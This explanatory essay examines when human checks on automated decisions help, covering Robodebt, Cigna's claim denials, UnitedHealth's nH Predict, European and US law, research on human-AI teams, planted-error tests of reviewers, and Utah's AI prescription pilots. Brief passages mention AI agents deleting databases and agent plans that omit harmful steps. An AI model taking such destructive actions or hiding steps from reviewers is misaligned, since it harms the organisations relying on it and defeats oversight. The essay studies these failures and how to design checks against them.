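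People who describe an incident often have a stake in how it is explained. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather blame a misconfigured account than its product. Employees who fear for their jobs may be more willing to blame AI, and a founder with angry customers may prefer to blame a supplier. Internal documents written before an incident became public are more useful than later statements, but they can also be wrong, and a draft may contain a claim that its author removed because it was mistaken. The reference to AI in Amazon's briefing could have been deleted to correct a mistake or to hide AI's role.

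Hindsight also makes incident reports harder to interpret. After a database is lost, investigators look for a check that would have saved it and usually find one missing. The same check may be missing from hundreds of other systems that never failed. To learn whether the check matters, investigators would have to compare systems with and without it.

All these failures happened in software, where logs record who changed what and people quickly notice an outage. A duplicate payment is much easier to overlook, so a payments office that reports few incidents may have good checks, or it may have no way to detect the errors its checks miss.

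Amazon's 90-day programme could produce better evidence than any of its outages. The company could compare failures in the 335 critical systems before, during and after the extra reviews, using its other systems to account for anything that affected all of them. It would also need to record how many changes the added reviewers stopped, how many of those were dangerous, and how long the reviews delayed harmless changes.

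## What happens when the decision concerns a person's health, money or rights?

When a benefits agency or a health insurer wrongly refuses someone, it keeps the money, so it has less reason to look for the mistake than a company that loses its own money when the invoice clerk misses a duplicate. The person refused has to notice the mistake, gather evidence and challenge the decision, often without knowing how the organisation reached it.

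The best-documented cases began before the AI-first policies of 2025, and one used fixed rules rather than AI. These cases are still relevant because each organisation changed the default, and courts or public inquiries later obtained records of how it did so.

### Robodebt and the officer who checked the file

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch used to be the start of an inquiry. Each year, compliance officers took the 20,000 or so files most likely to involve an overpayment, checked them, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. The department raised a debt only after these checks.

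From 2015 the department replaced this with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later investigated it. The inquiry's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), says the department planned to act on 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The computer sent recipients an income figure with instructions to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't respond, or couldn't disprove the figure, it averaged their income over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt.

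Averaging gives wrong results when income is uneven. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits in the second half, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's record covers the whole year, the system divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. The student then appears to have hidden income while on benefits. Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually received each fortnight, and the government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law.

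To clear the debt, the student needed payslips from as long as five years earlier, but the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want a former employer to learn that they had claimed benefits. The department also left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to make people respond online.

Many recipients never responded. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent made contact, partly because the department was writing to old addresses. Others logged on and confirmed their annual income figure, which was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with. It was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year.

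### Would keeping the officer have been enough?

An officer who followed the old procedure would have caught many of these errors, because a call to the student or the employer would have revealed when the job ended. The procedure protected people, and an officer's presence alone would not have done so. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled the cases, but the burden of proof had already moved to the recipient, and if nobody replied, staff still relied on the tax data to raise a debt.

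The new default also made mistakes harder to see. A debt that nobody disproved counted towards the savings, whether the recipient owed the money or had moved house and missed the letter. A high rate of unanswered letters could therefore look like success, because the government expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and one report described a young man's suicide. Ministers defended the Robodebt scheme, and it continued until November 2019, when the government announced it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaged income, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

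Information Age reported that 526,000 people received debt notices. AAP reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, and that the settlement was worth A$1.2 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Commission asked for a clear way to challenge automated decisions, a plain-language explanation on departments' websites, and publication of the rules so that outside experts could test them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated systems. It did not recommend ending automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all of its recommendations, at least in principle.

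### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, kept a doctor in its claims process. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of how Cigna's doctors reviewed claims for a group of routine tests and treatments.

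Cigna's PXDX program (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compared each treatment with a list of the conditions for which the insurer considered it appropriate. If the patient's condition wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. In two months of 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over the two months.

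Even before PXDX, Cigna often paid small claims without looking at them, because having a nurse and then a doctor process a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, for example, it was paying for every test of a patient's autonomic nerves. By adding this test to the PXDX list, it expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. PXDX made denials cheap enough for Cigna to make them the default for claims that didn't match the list.

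One of the patients, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

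Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and never prevented treatment, because the reviews came after treatment. The former executive who designed PXDX said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each claim individually would require many more doctors and make insurance more expensive. These are fair points. Some of the denials will have been correct under the patients' policies, but the published records don't show how many.

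In court, Cigna has also disputed the figure of 1.2 seconds. It says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Both sides agree that a doctor signed each denial, but the patients suing the company say the doctors were only rubber-stamping them.

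In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but allowed two others to continue, one for breach of Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News reported that the judge also dismissed three patients from the case because, by Cigna's account, the algorithm had not evaluated their insurance claims. A patient who receives a denial letter has no obvious way to find out before suing whether the algorithm was used.

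The court has not ruled on whether Cigna's process was lawful. By August 2026 the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Who notices a wrong denial?

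Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PXDX denial. If it wrongly denied 1,000 claims of $350 each and every appeal succeeded, it would pay 50 claims, totalling $17,500, and keep the other $332,500. Its records would show only 50 of the 1,000 mistakes.

In the invoice office, the break-even rule counted only the company's own losses. The result changes when a decision can also harm someone outside the company. When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the patient bears the loss and the insurer usually gains, so if a check catches the error, the insurer pays for both the doctor's time and the claim. A finance director who counts only the company's losses will find the check worthless, even though it may be well worth having when patients' losses are included. Appeals, lawsuits, fines and lost customers shift some of the patient's loss back to the company, but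 only when somebody finds the error.

Appeals are rare outside PXDX too. Rogin reported for PBS that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to federal data, and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. The appeals process therefore provides no information about the other denials, which number more than 48.9 million.

The same gap makes it easy to overstate an algorithm's errors. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, discusses widely shared posts about an insurer's AI with a "90% error rate". In the lawsuit behind those posts, the figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower. To find out, doctors with no stake in the result would have to review a random sample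 of denials.

### UnitedHealth and the length of a stay

That lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used it for patients in nursing facilities. The company covered their care through Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal health programme for older people. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide when to stop paying.

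UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services division, said the program was a guide to the help a patient might need, and that the company based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth also told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in decisions to issue notices ending coverage.

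It is less clear how much those employees were free to decide. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the number of days the program predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who gave someone the extra week they seemed to need would have missed it by a wide margin. If it applied to an average over many patients, employees would have had more room for judgement, but they would still have had to offset longer stays with shorter ones.

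The judge found that federal law overrode several of the patients' claims under state law. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients also argue that they overpaid for their insurance, since part of what they bought was a human review they didn't get.

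It took the patients more than two years to get a court order for much of the evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board had found. The company did not have to disclose the program's source code or data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using nH Predict and the company behind it, naviHealth. That increase is consistent with the patients' account, but other changes that came with naviHealth could also have caused it.

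No court has decided whether the program replaced doctors. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The case will be four years old by then, a long wait for the family of a patient who needed a few more weeks of care.

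### What counts as a human decision in Europe

European law addresses the difference between signing and deciding more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their case and contest the result.

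The rule still applies when a person merely signs off on an automated decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all relevant data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this test to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The court concluded that human involvement in those decisions had been little more than symbolic.

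In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a loan to a German applicant after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had agreed, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA had supposedly decided nothing. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

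The SCHUFA test depends on how much a score influences the decision, which is hard to measure. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether anyone checked. A court would also need to know what the bank's employee could see, how long they had to decide, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed. The patients suing UnitedHealth spent two years trying to get records like these.

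In February 2025 the Court of Justice made such evidence easier to obtain. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. Even with the explanation, she would still have to contest the refusal.

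### A looser rule in Britain and a later one in the EU

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but since February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make most significant decisions without a person. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. The old prohibition, with its exceptions, still applies to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

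The British Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the old law did, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". But for an ordinary loan or job application, the organisation no longer has to show that an exception applies before it fully automates the decision. Applicants who want a person to review the decision must ask afterwards, and if they behave like American patients, very few will.

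A lender that can approve a small loan in seconds may serve customers better than one whose staff take a week, and most applicants who get the loan don't need a human reviewer. That is a good reason to make AI the default, but doing so is harder to defend when applicants are wrongly refused and don't realise it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, pricing health insurance and screening job applicants. The start date of these requirements for stand-alone systems has moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

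Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so someone who monitors the system and can intervene may satisfy it. (Remote biometric identification is an exception, because two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.) A benefits agency could therefore comply with Article 14 and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if its overseer could stop the system but had no real part in decisions about individual claimants.

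### American laws that require a clinician

Several US states have written rules for insurers. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, can make that decision. A similar Texas ban on automated refusals took effect in September 2025. Both laws still let insurers automate approvals, where a mistake costs the insurer money but the patient still gets treatment.

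A rule that a doctor must decide would not have settled the dispute over PXDX, because Cigna maintains that its doctors did decide. The patients in that case already rely on an older California provision that allows only clinicians to make such denials. Arizona's stricter law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would be hard to reconcile with those requirements, but the law sets no minimum review time, and the main evidence of a breach would be the insurer's own logs.

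| Law | What it requires | Who has to act first | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real influence over significant decisions, unless an exception applies | The organisation, before it decides | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Human intervention on request for most automated decisions | The affected person, after the decision | In force since February 2026 |
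| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | The developer and the organisation using it | Applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 |
| California | A clinician decides whether care is medically necessary | The insurer, before it refuses | In force since January 2025 |
| Arizona | A medical director reviews each denial with independent judgement | The insurer, before it refuses | In force since July 2026 |

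State insurance laws also leave out many patients. They generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and federal law overrides most of them for Medicare Advantage plans like those in the UnitedHealth case. Federal rules do require a physician or other qualified professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's denials on medical grounds, but the protection again depends on what that person actually does.

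### Does a required human make a bad system respectable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and have trouble judging which advice is good.

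Green also argues that the requirement makes matters worse by legitimising the system. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable algorithm can adopt it by promising that an official will make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the official, who had little power to prevent it.

The evidence on automation bias supports much of his first argument, though the results vary too widely to show that human oversight always fails. The Cigna case illustrates his second. The company points out that PXDX sent claims to medical directors for "review and sign-off". Without the signatures, it would have had to defend letting a computer refuse medical claims by itself, which many states would not have allowed. The legal duty to involve a doctor did not prevent the bulk denials, and it gave Cigna a defence afterwards.

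Those who favour a legal duty can reply that the signature also gives patients a basis for a claim. The surviving contract claims against UnitedHealth rest on its promise to members that physicians would make the decisions, and they would have had no basis if the company had openly promised an algorithm. A named person can be questioned under oath about what they read and how long they took. A duty also gives conscientious staff a reason to refuse when a manager tells them to hurry. By contrast, Robodebt's designers at the Department of Human Services had removed the person a recipient might have telephoned.

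The right of appeal is a stronger part of this reply than the signature. The patient with the vitamin D deficiency lost twice when Cigna's own doctors reviewed the claim and won when an outsider read the file. But he was a physician, and he pursued the claim for seven months. Australians could also appeal against their debts to a tribunal, yet the scheme ran for years, because an appeal can correct one person's debt without changing the rule that produced it. The Commission recommended that the tribunal publish its significant first-level decisions and that the agency alert senior officials to them.

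Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, rather than removing people and leaving the algorithm in charge. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification. This could delay systems that would have treated people better than tired officials do, and an agency might treat the requirement as paperwork. But it would make the organisation that has the records responsible for supplying the evidence. In Robodebt's case, the most important evidence was available before the online system launched. The department's plan depended on recipients correcting its mistakes, but its own pilots had shown that most did not reply.

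## Which human checks are worth keeping, and which are better removed?

The best argument for removing a human check is that the person may make the results worse. A reviewer who can override a good system will sometimes correct its mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it was right, and the employer pays for the reviewer's time either way.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

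Across 370 comparisons, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). If scores follow a bell curve, an average result from people with AI would beat about 41 per cent of the results from the better performer alone.

The loss was in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creative tasks, such as producing text or images, the combination did better than the better performer alone (g = 0.19). That gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving an invoice is a decision, so the result for decision tasks is the relevant one for the clerk.

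Relative ability made an even larger difference. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54, but when the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. One team of researchers whose work Vaccaro and colleagues describe gave people AI systems of equal accuracy for two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
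| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

### When an override lowers accuracy

The condition is easy to write down. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The person improves accuracy only if

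(1 − a) × r > a × s

When an AI is right 73 per cent of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The bird-watchers easily exceeded that ratio. When the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. A reviewer who improved the results of last year's system may therefore worsen those of a more accurate system this year, even if the reviewer is just as skilled.

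The invoice agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 2,000 recommendations. A clerk who catches half of these errors still lowers accuracy if they wrongly query more than about one valid invoice in 4,000, and hardly anyone could stay within that limit.

But accuracy scores weight every mistake equally, even though some cost the company more than others. Suppose a needless query costs $20 on top of the $4 for the review. This clerk's reviews save an average of $1 each before counting needless queries, so the clerk can query one valid invoice in 20 and still break even. A clerk who wrongly queries one in 100 makes the office less accurate but still saves it money. Before a company removes a check because the AI scores better alone, it should estimate what each kind of mistake costs.

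### Newer models and the same pattern

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis came before generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October using only experiments with generative AI. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Goh's trial of doctors using GPT-4 fits the same pattern.

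In the newer analysis, results improved where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, so the researchers could conclude little about this approach. The improvement in the newer analysis may still reflect other features of the experiments, and the researchers call for controlled tests.

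These averages are a poor guide to any particular check for several reasons. The researchers compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone in that experiment. When the two are close, the winner has usually had some luck, so part of the apparent loss may be a statistical effect. A company also has to measure in advance whether its clerk or its agent is better. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it mostly covers models older than those now on sale. Stronger models will probably outperform people working alone on more tasks, so a reviewer would lower accuracy in more kinds of decisions.

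### What an accuracy score leaves out

A check can have purposes that an average score doesn't measure. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing people who have AI with people who don't makes more sense when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

Someone has to answer for a wrong decision, and a person the company refuses needs someone who can change the result. Neither requires a person to approve every case. A manager can be responsible for an AI agent's payments without approving each one, and an appeals officer gets involved only after a refusal. Few people appeal, though, so a company that relies on appeals also needs to review refusals that nobody has contested.

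Rare, severe errors are a stronger reason to keep a person checking actions before they happen. An experiment with a few dozen questions will seldom include a mistake that happens once in 2,000 cases, and one such mistake barely changes an average. An agent could make fewer errors than a clerk overall and still occasionally pay $2 million on a $2,000 invoice, which no clerk would do. An automatic payment limit would prevent that error for less money than a clerk, without the risk of fatigue.

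The office also needs people who can take over when the agent fails, and approving the agent's work prepares them poorly for that. These purposes justify keeping people in the organisation, but requiring someone to approve every file may serve those purposes badly.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

A company can plant errors to find out how well a clerk checks. Mitchell and colleagues call these items canaries and suggest that employers respond to missed ones by giving the clerk a break, a different task or retraining.

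Suppose the invoice company plants 100 errors over a year among the 25,000 files a clerk reviews. A clerk who catches half of all errors has a 97 per cent chance of stopping more than 40 of the planted ones, while a clerk who catches 30 per cent has a 98 per cent chance of stopping fewer than 40. It is much harder to tell the two clerks apart from ordinary records, because the agent makes only about 12 harmful errors a year in that many files. The extra reviews would cost about $400, and the company would also have to invent realistic errors and make sure it never pays a planted invoice.

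Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same method, which shows that planted errors can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. It is less certain that they keep reviewers alert from month to month. Mitchell and colleagues base that idea on earlier research and did not test it themselves.

The results can also mislead. If the planted errors were all transposed digits, the results would overstate how many errors clerks catch, because clerks catch those far more often than charges that break a contract. A clerk who meets more errors may also become more suspicious, so the catch rate could fall once the planting stops. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. The company should also run the planted errors through its automated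 checks, because a clerk adds protection only by catching errors that those checks miss.

In a random audit, an experienced colleague instead looks for real errors by rereading a sample of finished files, including those that neither the agent nor the clerk flagged. This is expensive when errors are rare. If the clerk lets through one harmful error in every 4,000 files, an audit of 500 files would cost $10,000 at $20 a file and have only a 12 per cent chance of finding one.

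Audits are much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 5 per cent of an insurer's refusals are wrong, a random sample of 500 refusals would contain about 25 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points.

The 2026 analysis relied on sampled checks because AI agents did nearly all the work. They screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from another developer checked a further 30. Vaccaro and colleagues fairly describe this as a sanity check. The second AI found no wrong figures in its 30 papers, but by the rule of three, up to a tenth of all the papers could still contain one.

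### Plans, limits and the chance to undo

Some designs ask a person to judge fewer things, such as an agent's plan, which takes a few minutes per task to review. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, but that doesn't show how many dangerous plans they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do. A developer who does that may approve a harmless plan and miss a harmful step that was never in it. A test could measure how often reviewers miss dangerous steps by planting some in the plan and others only in the work that follows.

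Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing related actions as a batch. The agent completes a unit of work, then shows the reviewer everything it has changed. This suits unmerged code, but it comes too late for an email or bank transfer that has already gone out.

A limit on what the agent can reach works no matter how tired the reviewer is. If the invoice agent has no credential for changing bank details, the clerk doesn't have to notice an attempt to change them. Engineers must build and maintain these limits, and the agent can no longer do some legitimate jobs that need the access it lost. The evidence comes mostly from incidents. At PocketOS, a narrower credential would have prevented the deletion, and Replit chose to separate its databases after its own loss. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is simple enough that these cases are persuasive.

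Making actions reversible helps when a limit is impractical. The invoice company could hold the first payment to any new bank account for 24 hours, or keep backups that its agents can't delete. The hold delays payment to some suppliers, and the backups take up storage. A hold protects the company only if someone looks at the payment before the hold ends.

### Owners, rotation and practice

Naming an owner for each agent is easy to announce but harder to do properly, because the owner needs time to examine the agent's work and authority to stop it. The evidence is mixed, since simply telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from approval, and that employers should remove output targets that discourage scrutiny.

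To stop skills from fading, Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Matching invoices by hand one day a month would take about 5 per cent of a clerk's working time. If clerks make more matching errors than the agent, the company could have the agent recheck that day's invoices before they are paid.

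The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that a rotation would preserve skill. Its doctors still performed some examinations without AI, much as a rotation would require, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. The drop may have had other causes. Neither that study nor the Norwegian trial compared different amounts of practice, so neither shows whether one day a month is enough.

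Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures because each has gaps. They concede that users may dislike systems designed to slow them down. That matters in an AI-first workplace, where a manager may have to justify every added minute.

### Choosing in the invoice office

Human approval of small, routine payments is the best candidate for removal. An automated check can compare the documents and look for duplicates, a mistake costs little, and the company can often recover the money. To test whether removal is safe, the company could randomly send half of these invoices to the clerk, release the rest after the automated checks, and audit both halves equally carefully. If both halves contain about the same number of errors over a large enough number of invoices, the clerk's time is better spent on other work.

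Changes of bank details are different because a fraudulent change can send a large sum to a criminal, and the clerk can check by telephoning the supplier on a number already in the company's records. The call gives the clerk information that wasn't in the file, whereas a clerk who only rereads what the agent read is likely to be misled by the same forged letter. The compliance officers who checked debts before Robodebt were also useful because they asked employers for facts that the computer lacked.

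Removing a weak check on refusals requires more care than removing a weak check on payments. If an insurer's doctors sign denials without reading them, their signatures add little protection, but removing the doctors would leave patients with nobody who had even nominally considered their case. The insurer could automate approvals and give the doctors fewer denials to review, with more time for each. That would cost the insurer money, which is one reason to let someone else decide whether the check is worth keeping.

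### Utah's first 500 patients

Some organisations have arrangements meant to make those who want less review earn it. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

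The physician reviews the file before treatment starts only for the first 100 patients. After that the review is an audit, since a patient may already be using the cream when the physician reads the file. Whether these numbers are large enough depends on how common the harm is. The table shows the chance that a harm occurs at least once in a group of patients.

| True rate of harm | 100 patients | 250 patients | 500 patients |
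|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Checking 500 patients is enough to expose a common fault, such as an AI that regularly misreads one of the answers patients give. But a group that size will probably include no cases of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. Even if the physician finds no harm in all 500, the true rate could still be 6 in 1,000, or 60 people in the first 10,000. The physician can also miss harm, because a reaction that starts weeks later, or that depends on something the patient left out, may not appear in the file. Restricting the AI to a short list of skin treatments probably protects patients from severe harm better than checking 500 patients does.

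In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic has since January 2026 renewed existing prescriptions for more serious conditions, such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and physicians then review a random sample of about 10 per cent, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore. Counting each class separately is sensible because a fault that affects one kind of drug could go unnoticed in a total for all of them.

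Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. The remaining 1 per cent might be reasonable alternatives or dangerous mistakes, and the average doesn't distinguish them. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would produce about 100 disagreements, and a safety reviewer would want to read all of them.

The continuing sample is more useful for finding rare harms than the initial threshold. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 renewals, reviewing 10 per cent of 10,000 renewals gives a 63 per cent chance of including at least one case, compared with 22 per cent for the first 250 reviews. But someone has to add up the results over many months, since a single week's sample will nearly always contain no cases.

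Utah puts the burden of proof on the company at the start. The burden stays with the company only if a bad result can stop the move to lighter review, because the pilot will reach its hundredth patient whether the first 99 did well or badly. Once a pilot is running, its critics may also have to justify stopping it. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Less than six months later, the state approved Nolla's pilot.

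The Utah Department of Commerce says that such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology, and that 12-month trials let the state collect data before it makes policy. That is a good reason to run a pilot, because nobody would otherwise learn how the AI performs. Patients may also get cheaper and faster treatment. The state will have enough data to make decisions about common errors much sooner than about rare ones.

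### OpenAI's safety cases

Utah relies largely on a count, whereas OpenAI requires a structured argument, called a safety case, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that a safety case combines safety claims, which OpenAI defines as specific assertions about a model that evidence can test, and states its assumptions, its uncertainties and the risk that remains.

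A company can use an argument to address harms that are too rare to measure in trials. For example, if it has correctly established that an agent has no connection to any network, it doesn't need 10,000 trials to show that the agent can't email a customer's file.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores.) The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

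OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into stages of research, use by staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI therefore requires evidence before it gives the models behind its agents more freedom, even though it told its staff to turn to agents first.

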